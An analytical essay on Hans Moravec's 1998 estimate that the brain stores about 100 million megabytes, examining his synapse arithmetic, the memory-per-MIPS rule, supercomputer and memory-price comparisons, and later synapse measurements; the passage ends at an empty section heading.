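# Moravec's 1998 estimate that the human brain stores about 100 million megabytes

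## What Moravec estimated and how he reached the number

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the human brain stores about 100 million megabytes. In the paper, he worked out how much speed and memory a computer would need to match a person's general intellectual performance, and predicted that cheap machines would have both in the 2020s. The paper is mainly about speed, and its argument for the memory figure takes three sentences.

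The *Journal of Transhumanism* received the paper in December 1997 and, according to Carnegie Mellon's record, published it in volume 1, March 1998. The journal later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and the paper now circulates under the journal's new name. The text is also a chapter of Moravec's book *Robot*, then forthcoming from Oxford University Press. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), an extract from the book that he put on his website, contains the passages on the retina and on memory almost word for word. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that the paper read like part of a popular book and dealt with none of the likely objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed, writing that he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them. His memory estimate is rough, and he gave no margin of error for it.

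A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. More generally, something with N equally likely states holds log2 N bits. Eight bits make a byte, so a byte can distinguish 2^8, or 256, states. A megabyte is a million bytes, so 100 million megabytes is 10^14 bytes, which is 100 terabytes or 8 × 10^14 bits. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another, and its strength changes with experience.

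### Speed, from the retina

To estimate the brain's processing power, Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a comparable job. The retina sends its output down the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre signals differences in light across one small patch of the image, or from one moment to the next. He counted this as a million detections of edges and motion, repeated about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, which gives:

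100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and so put the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, handled chess positions as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer would have. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess for it would have made the check fit any estimate above 3 million MIPS.

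The memory figure depends on the kind of imitation Moravec had in mind, which was very efficient programs that reproduce what an assembly of about a thousand neurons does as a group, without following each cell. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded is probably too little to simulate a real one, since a neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second.

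### Memory, from the synapses

Moravec estimated memory separately, by counting parts. He started from the premise that a nervous system stores most of its memory in its synapses, which he said the best available evidence supported, though he cited no source. Another passage in the paper points the same way. The human genome has only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons, so he supposed that the brain begins as largely regular tissue, which learning then shapes.

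He put the number of synapses at 100 trillion, a thousand for each neuron. Molecular changes, he went on, can leave a synapse in any of a number of distinguishable states, "lets say one byte's worth". The rest is multiplication:

10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes = 100 million megabytes

Moravec assumed that each synapse stores one byte. He cited no measurement for this, and neuroscientists published theirs only later. An error in the assumed number of states per synapse has a fairly small effect on the total, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. If each synapse had 16 distinguishable states instead of 256, it would hold four bits, and the total would fall by half. Doubling the total would require 65,536 states per synapse. An error in the number of synapses, however, changes the total by the same factor.

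Others had made similar calculations before. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described estimates that assume 10^13 to 10^15 synapses and a few bits for each. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, had already come close to his 1998 number, putting the equivalent of a human brain at less than 10^15 bits, or 125 million megabytes, but he did not show how he got there. A mailing-list post by John Clark, *NEURO* (1997), may explain the figure. Clark recalled that Moravec had assumed ten bits per synapse, which gives exactly 10^15 bits for 100 trillion synapses. He added that ten was by then known to be far too many.

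After this multiplication, Moravec compared the brain with computers. He observed that throughout the history of computing, machines had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. His estimates for the brain were 100 million of each, and he remarked that the ratio "seems to hold for nervous systems too!" He did not derive the memory figure of 10^14 bytes from this ratio. He explained the match by saying that people configure computers to respond on human time scales, so the machines end up with a similar ratio of memory to speed.

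Per neuron, the two matching figures are a thousand synapses of one byte each and a thousand instructions per second. The two figures were derived independently, so the match is a real comparison, though both numbers are very round.

### What the number is a measure of

Moravec plotted his estimates in a diagram that places animals, machines and people by speed and memory. The version from *Robot*, *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (Moravec, 1998), rates each of them by the "smallest universal computer needed to mimic their behavior", where a universal computer is one that can run any program. The 100 million megabytes are thus the memory a computer would need to behave like a person, rather than a count of the facts, faces and skills that a person remembers.

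The diagram is also coarse by design. Both axes are logarithmic, and each division represents a factor of a thousand, so a tenfold error would move the human entry by only a third of a division. Moravec warned that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for its task.

An earlier version of this diagram, with bits per second on one axis and bits on the other, appears in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). In that essay, Moravec treated each of 40 billion neurons as either firing or silent, which gave 40 billion bits, or five gigabytes, for the brain's state at a given moment. His 1998 figure is about 20,000 times larger because he counted the states of synapses instead of neurons.

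Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each could hold gives the brain's structural capacity. This supports the memory figure in the diagram only if a computer must keep a record of every synapse. In estimating speed, however, Moravec assumed that a program could treat a thousand neurons as a group and skip the detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted this inconsistency at the time in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He also thought one byte per synapse was reasonable, but he argued that if such shortcuts reduce the speed needed by a factor of a thousand, they should probably reduce the memory needed by at least a factor of ten. The machine would then need at most 10 million megabytes, and the ratio would be at most a tenth of a megabyte per MIPS.

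### How much the agreement is worth

The match between the two routes depends on the processing estimate, which had recently changed. Moravec (2004) described the change in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about a trillion operations per second, or a million MIPS. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, he instead scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations per second. He repeated that value in *The Universal Robot*, an essay written before the 1998 paper. For *Robot* he kept his estimate of a billion operations per second for the retina but scaled by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the result tenfold, to 100 trillion operations per second.

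If Moravec had kept his older estimate of computing power, the brain would have come out at ten megabytes per MIPS instead of one. His memory estimate had barely changed since 1992, so the match came from his switch from neurons to volume as the basis for estimating computing power. He gave the size of neurons as his reason for the switch, and there is no sign that he made it to produce the match. Still, the one-to-one match is poorly founded, because it depends on a choice of method that changed one of the two quantities tenfold.

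Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, questioned this choice in the journal's peer commentary. He wrote that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his arithmetic implies that it might be too large, since the smaller multiplier gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Merkle had faced the same uncertainty in *Brain limits* when he scaled his own retina estimate by neuron count. He used multipliers from 100 to 10,000, which gave a range of 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

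Moravec replied that volume, or mass, is a much better guide than the number of cells. Evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so it should favour the most effective computation per unit of volume. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty with fifty synapses each. He granted that the retina is not typical. Because it has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to be more densely packed than other tissue, in which case he had overestimated the brain. But the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, may have evolved better designs, which would mean his estimate was too low.

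The reply reasonably defends comparing the retina and brain by volume, but it doesn't address whether the retina's measurements are right. The 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A human retina lines well over half the inside of an eyeball more than two centimetres across, so its area is closer to ten square centimetres than one. At Moravec's thickness, its volume would be about half a cubic centimetre, and the brain would be about 3,000 times as large. The same argument would then yield 3 million MIPS and about 30 megabytes per MIPS.

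Sandberg also estimated the brain's speed a different way and got a much higher figure. He grouped the neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 10^8 columns of roughly a hundred cells. If each column connects to one per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second along each link, and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS. He agreed with Moravec on memory, writing that one byte per synapse seemed to be borne out by experience with modelling. His two figures give a hundredth of a megabyte per MIPS. Bostrom's upper bound for speed is higher still. He counted every signal at every synapse, with no allowance for redundancy, and reached about 10^17 operations per second.

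With memory fixed at 100 million megabytes, and one operation taken as one instruction, the ratio therefore depends on the method as follows.

| Method for the brain's speed | MIPS | Megabytes per MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Switching operations, early 1970s | 1 million | 100 |
| Retina scaled by number of neurons, 1980s | 10 million | 10 |
| Retina scaled by volume, 1998 | 100 million | 1 |
| Spikes between cortical columns, 1998 | 10 billion | 0.01 |
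| Signals at every synapse, upper bound, 1998 | 100 billion | 0.001 |

The ratios span five orders of magnitude, and one megabyte per MIPS is somewhere in the middle. The match is compatible with these estimates, but it provides little support for the assumption of one byte per synapse.

Moravec rejected Sandberg's larger number. He answered that one learns little from counting switching events, because the way a system is organized can greatly change how much useful work each event does: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." This is a fair point about speed, but it is also an objection to his own memory figure, which he reached by counting components without considering what they contribute to behaviour.

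Another exchange in the commentary shows the same weakness. Paul Hughes suggested that microtubules, protein filaments inside each neuron, might take part in computation, and that Moravec would then have to revise both speed and memory by at least a factor of 100. Wlodzislaw Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. Moravec answered that his comparison starts from the retina as a working whole, so the result already includes whatever happens inside its cells. That answer supports his speed estimate of 100 million MIPS but not the 100 million megabytes, which he calculated from synapses and which therefore leaves out anything the brain stores elsewhere.

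## The rule that memory should grow with speed

Moravec took the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS from the history of computers. The earliest electronic machines, he wrote, had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million of each, and supercomputers of 1990 had a billion. The largest supercomputers of the late 1990s did a trillion calculations per second and could have a trillion bytes. Speed and memory had both grown several hundred million times, while their ratio stayed near one. Moravec gave round powers of ten and named no machine for any of them, so his figures would be the same even if the true ratios had varied between a third and three.

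A machine with one megabyte of memory per MIPS has one byte for each instruction it can carry out in a second, so a program that handles one byte per instruction needs one second to go through the whole memory. Moravec called this time the machine's time constant, and he thought one second "a nice human interval". A machine with a much shorter time constant seems fast but has room only for small programs, while one with a much longer time constant has room for large programs but runs them unpleasantly slowly.

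### The Macintosh and the next dollar

Moravec's one worked example is Apple's early Macintosh line. The four models below all ran at half a MIPS, while their memory grew.

| Model | Megabytes | Time constant | Moravec's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh, 1984 | 1/8 | 0.25 seconds | Very fast |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 | 1 second | Tolerable speed with larger programs |
| Mac Plus | 1 | 2 seconds | Verging on slow |
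| Mac Classic | 4 | 8 seconds | Intolerably slow |

The Mac Classic executed as many instructions per second as the original Mac, but it seemed slow because people ran larger programs on it. The example also shows how loose the rule is, since Apple sold machines with a 32-fold range of ratios in one product line, and Moravec found ratios from a quarter of a second to nearly two seconds usable.

He attributed the constant ratio to buyers, who keep speed and memory in proportion by deciding which is the better use of their next dollar. If so, the ratio should depend on prices, and sensible buyers would have settled on a different one if memory had become much cheaper or more expensive relative to processors. A programmer can save memory by packing several items into one byte, but the program then needs extra instructions to unpack them. Gray and Putzolu (1985), in *The 5 Byte Rule for Trading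 Memory for CPU Time*, calculated that it was worth using five bytes of main memory to save one instruction per second, which means that five megabytes cost about as much as one MIPS.

Moravec allowed exceptions for machines that work faster or slower than people. Video processors and the controllers of high-performance aircraft have many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras and automatic data libraries have many megabytes for each MIPS. He extended the idea to living things. Flying insects seem to be a few times faster than people, so they may have more MIPS than megabytes. Plants may remember a lot and process it slowly.

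### Amdahl's rule

Engineers already knew the ratio as a rule of Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM. In *Petascale Computational Systems*, Bell, Gray and Szalay (2005) stated it as a law that a balanced system has one megabyte of memory per MIPS. They noted that the ratio had risen over the years but still thought the law was a decent rule of thumb.

Amdahl himself gave more than one ratio. An employee of Amdahl Corporation asked him about the rule by telephone and posted his answer to an online discussion group (Flynn, 1991, *Amdahl's Rule*). Amdahl said that the cost of memory for the IBM 709 series had influenced the figure of one megabyte per MIPS. He found two megabytes more reasonable on the next machine, the 7090, and still did when he was designing the 360 and 370 series. The clearest evidence came from the 370s, whose 24-bit addresses could reach only 16 megabytes.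 Once the machines hit that limit, faster processors got no more work done. The report is second-hand, but it describes something close to an experiment, in which speed rose while memory stayed fixed.

Keating (1994), in *Amdahl law, 1MIPS need 1MB mem & 1Mb/s I/O*, thought that by the 1990s ten MIPS per megabyte was a more appropriate ratio, because a program needs several instructions to do anything useful with a byte.

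Amdahl's version is also relevant to Moravec's claim that the ratio comes from human time scales. Machines like the 7090 mostly ran batches of jobs, with nobody waiting at a keyboard for a reply. Their ratio was still near one or two megabytes per MIPS, which Amdahl attributed to the price of memory and the work customers wanted done.

### From computers to brains

A rule about purchases applies to brains only if some biological process makes similar choices between memory and speed. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, since it balances competing uses of tissue and energy, and Moravec appealed to that kind of economy when he defended comparing the retina and the brain by volume. But there is no reason to expect the relative amounts of tissue and energy needed for storing and signalling to match the relative prices of memory chips and processors. A synapse also both stores and signals,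 so an animal that grows more synapses gets more of both.

Moravec also argues that because people respond within a second or so, a machine that imitates them should be able to run through its memory in about that time. This argument doesn't depend on what buyers want, but it holds only if each response uses most of the memory. Someone asked for the capital of France does not first go through every face and tune they know. If a typical response used a thousandth of the machine's memory, the machine could have a thousand megabytes per MIPS and answer as quickly as one that had a megabyte per MIPS and used all of it.

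The exceptions weaken the argument further. Moravec accepted different ratios for insects, plants and security cameras, each for a plausible reason, and he could also have found a reason for a brain to have ten megabytes per MIPS. The rule makes 10^14 bytes seem natural for a brain of 100 million MIPS, but it is too flexible to check that number.

### The ratio on current machines

Supercomputers no longer follow the rule, at least by the usual measure of their speed. The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, kept first place on the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) puts its memory at roughly 13 petabytes, or 13 million billion bytes.

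The TOP500 ranks machines by floating-point operations per second rather than MIPS. A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have fractional parts. A single instruction on a modern processor can perform many of these operations, while other instructions, such as those that fetch data, perform none. There is therefore no fixed conversion rate between the two measures, and the time constants below are only roughly comparable with Moravec's.

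The table uses two benchmarks. Linpack, which decides the ranking, solves a huge set of linear equations, which suits the hardware very well. HPCG is closer to the data-heavy work of many real applications. The speeds come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and the memory sizes from Dongarra's report.

| Machine | Memory (petabytes) | Linpack (petaflops) | Time constant | HPCG (petaflops) | Time constant |
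|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 13 | 2,198 | 0.006 seconds | 22.0 | 0.6 seconds |
| El Capitan | 5.9 | 1,809 | 0.003 seconds | 17.4 | 0.3 seconds |
| Frontier | 9.6 | 1,353 | 0.007 seconds | 14.1 | 0.7 seconds |
| Fugaku | 4.85 | 442 | 0.011 seconds | 16.0 | 0.3 seconds |

By the Linpack measure, LineShine has about 1/170 of the memory the rule requires. Bell and his co-authors applied Amdahl's law to future machines and assigned a computer of this class an exabyte (a thousand petabytes) of main memory for every 10^18 operations per second. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, LineShine has the speed of about 22,000 human brains and the memory of 130 in Moravec's units.

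The HPCG columns are much closer to the old rule, with every machine between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. This is partly because HPCG counts only arithmetic, and counting all instructions would make the times shorter. Still, the results suggest that designers added arithmetic units far faster than they added memory, and that most of those units sit idle on data-heavy work.

Memory had begun to lag behind speed by the time Moravec wrote. The 1994 review *Computers for Lattice Field Theories* described plans for machines to simulate the physics of quarks, with about 0.025 words of memory for each operation per second. At eight bytes per word, that is a time constant of 0.2 seconds. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) recounts that scientists later warned repeatedly that memory per processor core was falling with each generation. The paper suggests that much of their demand for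 memory was a legacy of wasteful program design, and that the right balance depends on the application.

Graphics cards have even less memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, has 16 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of about 56 trillion floating-point operations per second. Its time constant is about 0.0003 seconds, roughly 3,500 times shorter than Moravec's one second.

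### The price of 100 terabytes

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He was nearly right about speed. If one floating-point operation again counts as one instruction, the $999 card reaches a little over half of his target, several years before 2030. But it has less than a six-thousandth of the 100 million megabytes he estimated for the brain.

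Buying the missing memory separately would be very expensive. According to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026), a 64-gigabyte module of server memory cost $820 to $950 on contract in February 2026, and $2,200 to $2,500 on the spot market. It takes about 1,560 such modules to hold 10^14 bytes, which comes to:

- $1.3 million to $1.5 million at contract prices
- $3.4 million to $3.9 million at spot prices

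Those prices came after contract prices had risen by 80 to 120 per cent in a single quarter, in line with a forecast for early 2026 reported in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Contract prices beat forecasts again in the second quarter, with AI as the main source of growth, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). The shortage does not explain why Moravec's forecast failed, because the same memory would have cost roughly $600,000 to $800,000 before that one-quarter jump, still hundreds of times his $1,000.

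Disk storage costs far less than main memory. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) took the capacity of a human brain to be 10 to 100 terabytes and estimated that this much storage would cost $300 to $3,000, at about $30 per terabyte. That price is out of date, but even at ten times the price, 100 terabytes would cost $30,000, less than a fortieth of the lowest estimate for main memory.

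Main memory costs more because a processor can reach any byte in it within a fraction of a microsecond. A hard disk takes thousands of times longer because it has to move a mechanical arm and wait for the platter to turn. Reading a whole disk is also slow. In 2005, Bell and his colleagues assumed disks that held one terabyte and read 100 megabytes per second. A hundred of them would hold Moravec's 10^14 bytes, but reading them all in parallel would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Reading the same data in one second would take a million disks.

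Whether the forecast failed on memory therefore depends on how often a humanlike machine would need each byte. Gray and Putzolu calculated that, at 1985 prices, data belonged in main memory if a program used it at least about every five minutes. If most of what a person knows goes unused for days at a time, a machine could keep it on disk, and a household could already afford enough disk storage a decade ago. But if thinking constantly involves most of the synapses, the machine needs main memory, and Moravec's price was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

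### Whether speed or memory would come first

In the 1990s, forecasters disagreed about whether speed or memory would hold machines back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, expected machines to match the brain's speed before its memory. He assumed that the brain has 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10^16 per second in total, and a memory of 10^14 values stored at the synapses. He expected chips to double both their number of computing elements and the speed of each element every 18 months, so a neural computer's speed would quadruple while its memory only doubled. A personal computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019.

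He was right about the order, though both dates passed without such a machine. The speed of individual elements largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, which ended one of his two doublings. The 2025 graphics card still reaches only about 1/350 of his speed target. He seems to have based his memory date on disks. Counting back 27 years at one doubling every 18 months gives a starting point of about 400 million values in 1992, which was the size of a good hard disk at the time and about a hundred times the main memory of an ordinary PC.

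Bostrom concluded that speed was more likely than memory to limit a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the brain. He accepted the rule of about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second, so a computer fast enough to handle them would have about 100 bytes per synapse, far more than the one byte he thought necessary. Moravec's shortcuts did not change his view, since he expected them to save memory as well as computation.

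The argument was sound as long as the rule held. LineShine now has about 0.6 bytes of memory for every 100 operations per second, measured by Linpack, and the graphics card has 0.03. Memory is now the tighter limit, even on Bostrom's assumptions.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran into this limit when they simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. Those nodes have 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, about 106 bytes per synapse, yet the researchers describe the memory for synaptic data as a critical bottleneck. They therefore compressed the index of connections and regenerated synapses when needed instead of storing them. The simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops, about one per cent of LineShine's Linpack speed.

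A simulator of this kind needs so much memory because it must store more than the strength of each synapse. It must also store the signal's delay and which neuron is at the other end. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, unless the program can compress the list. Moravec's single byte per synapse covers the synapse's state but not the wiring.

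## How many synapses there are and how much each can store

Moravec multiplied 100 trillion synapses by one byte per synapse. Measurements published since 1998 put the storage of one synapse at roughly half a byte or less, while most estimates of the number of synapses are higher than his. One correction lowers the product and the other raises it, so it has changed less than either factor.

### Counting synapses

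Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) collected published estimates, which vary widely. A standard neuroscience textbook gives Moravec's number, 10^14, or a thousand per neuron. Other sources give up to 15,000 per neuron. A study of small blocks of cortex, covering 158 neurons and about 4.5 million synapses, found an average of nearly 30,000 per neuron.

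Nowinski cites about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. If that is right, the neocortex alone has one and a half times as many synapses as Moravec estimated for the whole brain, although it contains about a seventh of the brain's neurons.

*More than MACs* (2025) gives the usual range as 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the whole brain, with a median of about 6,000 per neuron, or roughly 5 × 10^14 for 86 billion neurons. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, but says the number of synapses is much less certain than the number of neurons. One of its sources for the wider range, a website, gives no citation or explanation. Moravec's count is therefore at the bottom of the usual range and probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

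### Measuring a single synapse

Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are tiny knobs on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. The larger the head of the spine, the stronger the synapse tends to be, so researchers can estimate strength from electron-microscope images. To convert sizes into bits, they also need to know how precisely the brain sets them. If two synapses with the same history could end up very different in size, a small difference in size would carry no information.

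Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to measure this precision. They reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block contained 287 complete spines. In a few places, one axon (a neuron's outgoing fibre) made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair had received the same signals and were on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so experience should have made them equally strong.

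The paired spine heads were nearly identical in volume. Across 17 pairs, ten from this block and seven from two other rats, the median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean) was 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines paired at random.

Among the paired spines, head volumes differed by a factor of 60 from smallest to largest. The researchers worked out how many sizes fit into that range if each one varies by 8.3 per cent and an ideal observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time:

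number of sizes = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

log2 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

The factor of 1.015 comes from the 69 per cent criterion, and each size is about 17 per cent larger than the one below it. The criterion is common in studies of perception but very lenient for a memory device, since it allows errors almost a third of the time. Raising it to 95 per cent has a fairly small effect, as the same formula still gives 14 or 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits.

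The small sample is a bigger worry, because both the precision and the 60-fold range come from the few paired spines, not from all 287. Bartol and colleagues calculated that random pairs would match as well only about once in 5,000 tries. This is good evidence that the paired spines are alike, but it doesn't establish that the variation is exactly 8.3 per cent. They also excluded a group of three spines that shared one axon terminal, where the middle spine was larger than the other two, though they thought including the group would have made little difference.

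These synapses are also unreliable from one signal to the next. An incoming pulse, or spike, often fails to release any transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. If release happens with probability p, the number of spikes needed to average out this randomness to a variation of 0.083 is:

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

For p = 0.1 this is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. For p = 0.5 it is about 145 spikes, or two and a half minutes. The synapse can therefore reach its precise size only by averaging its activity over minutes. A single spike cannot reveal that size, whereas reading a byte in a computer gives its exact value every time.

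### Later estimates

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the block again with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads into non-overlapping bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair, and got 24 bins. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, which takes account of how often each size occurs:

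H = Σ p log2(1/p)

Here p is the share of spines in each bin. If all 24 sizes were equally common, H would be 4.59 bits. Because some are more common than others, H was 4.1 bits.

The new method is less sensitive to outliers. When the researchers added a single very large spine from an older study, the 2015 method jumped from 26 sizes to 39, while the new one went from 24 to 25. They concluded that the earlier method tended to overestimate the number of sizes. However, the two studies used the same tissue, so their agreement is not a replication. The ten pairs in the new analysis had a median variation of 0.12 instead of 0.083, but the count of sizes stayed similar, partly because the new method used the full set of spines, which covered a 163-fold range. The standard error on the 24 sizes was 5.4.

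*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) uses published spine sizes from several mammals, including humans, and several brain regions. From spine volumes and areas, it estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or about four to ten distinguishable states. Its estimate for rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, well below the 4.1 to 4.7 bits from the reconstructed block. These results depend on the assumed size of random molecular fluctuations, because smaller fluctuations allow finer distinctions. The 2015 study estimated the noise more directly, from matched pairs, but used far less tissue.

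Spine length gave a higher figure, about four to five bits. This is weaker evidence of storage, because Bartol and colleagues found that spine neck lengths did not match well within pairs. If two synapses with the same history end up with different neck lengths, the variety of lengths may be mostly noise. More generally, entropy measures how varied the sizes are, and a set of random sizes can have high entropy without recording anything.

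### What the product comes to

With Moravec's 10^14 synapses and 4.7 bits each, the total is 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 terabytes, a little over half his estimate. With 10^15 synapses, it is about 590 terabytes. The table gives the structural capacity in terabytes for a range of synapse counts. The values for bits per synapse are Karbowski and Urban's lowest and highest, the 2015 measurement, and Moravec's one byte.

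| Synapses | 1.9 bits | 3.4 bits | 4.7 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^14 (Moravec) | 24 | 43 | 59 | 100 |
| 1.8 × 10^14 (AI Impacts, low) | 43 | 77 | 106 | 180 |
| 3.2 × 10^14 (AI Impacts, high) | 76 | 136 | 188 | 320 |
| 1 × 10^15 (top of usual range) | 238 | 425 | 588 | 1,000 |

The measured values for bits per synapse give a total of 43 to 188 terabytes across AI Impacts' range of synapse counts. Moravec's 100 terabytes is near the middle of that range because he assumed too few synapses but too many bits for each. At 4.7 bits per synapse, it would take 1.7 × 10^14 synapses to store his total.

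AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives a best guess of 10 to 100 terabytes, although its own synapse count, at one byte per synapse, would give 180 to 320 terabytes. It deferred to a 2012 article by Forrest Wickman, who reported 10 to 100 terabytes as the view of most computational neuroscientists, with guesses ranging from one terabyte to 2.5 petabytes. This is little help in checking Moravec, because Wickman explained the estimates by the same multiplication Moravec used, 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, which gives the top of the range.

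### The petabyte headlines

The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016) publicized a much larger figure. In it, Terrence Sejnowski, a senior author of the 2015 study, said the new measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte". The study itself gives an estimate in bits per synapse but no total for the brain.

A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, so storing one at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, which is above the usual range. Even 10^15 synapses would store about 40 per cent less than a petabyte. The headline figure is therefore so large mainly because of a high synapse count and some generous rounding.

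Whether the increase is tenfold depends on what is compared. Bartol said in the press release that there were ten times more discrete sizes of synapses than people had thought. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, scientists had previously distinguished only small, medium and large. Going from three sizes to 26 is nearly a ninefold increase in the number of sizes but only a threefold increase in bits, from 1.6 to 4.7. According to the press release, the earlier assumption was one to two bits, which makes the gain between 2.4-fold and 4.7-fold.

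The measured 4.7 bits per synapse was less than the byte, or 8 bits, that Moravec assumed. A tenfold rise to one petabyte implies an earlier estimate of 100 terabytes, which is his figure, but anyone who got that figure by assuming a byte per synapse should have lowered it after the measurement. Bartol was more cautious about the whole brain, telling Scientific American that a precise measurement of its capacity was still "a long way off".

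The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) repeated the tenfold claim, this time for the second analysis of the tissue, which had found slightly fewer sizes than the first.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) also uses the larger total, adopting 10^15 bytes as an order-of-magnitude estimate for the brain's memory. The paper cites 10^14 to 10^15 synapses with "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states" each, which confuses states with bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits, for a total of 28 to 280 terabytes. The correct figure of 4.7 bits per synapse gives 59 to 590 terabytes, still below the paper's estimate. The mistake does not affect the paper's main results, which concern processing speed.

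### Writing down the wiring

Nowinski also arrived at petabytes, but he was estimating the storage needed for a complete map of the brain's synapses. In his simplest model, each synapse has an entry identifying two neurons and the terminal on each. A neuron's number takes five bytes and a terminal's takes two, so the entry takes 14 bytes. Leaving out repeated information reduces it to nine bytes, while adding the position and radius of each terminal raises it to as much as 46.

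The total depends on the number of neurons, which he varied from 30 to 138 billion, and the number of synapses per neuron, which he varied from 1,000 to 30,000. He halved the product of the two because every synapse joins two neurons. His estimates range from 0.14 to 95 petabytes. For Moravec's 100 trillion synapses, the simplest map, which omits synapse strengths, would take 0.9 to 1.4 petabytes, about ten times Moravec's memory estimate.

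Some of this wiring stores memory, since learning creates and removes synapses as well as changing their strength. But counting a full address for every connection overstates the information in the wiring, because an axon can form a synapse only where it passes close to a dendrite. If each neuron could reach 100,000 others, picking one of them would take 17 bits, rather than the 37 needed to pick one from the whole brain.

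Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) modelled this kind of rewiring in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*. In a small example, they stored patterns in a network of 49 synapses, then removed the 21 that the patterns did not use. The network worked as before with the remaining 28, so it stored more information per synapse. In larger simulated networks, continual rewiring moved synapses to where they were needed to store memories, which greatly increased the storage per synapse. A calculation based only on synaptic strengths leaves out the storage gained from rewiring.

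### From a block of rat tissue to a human brain

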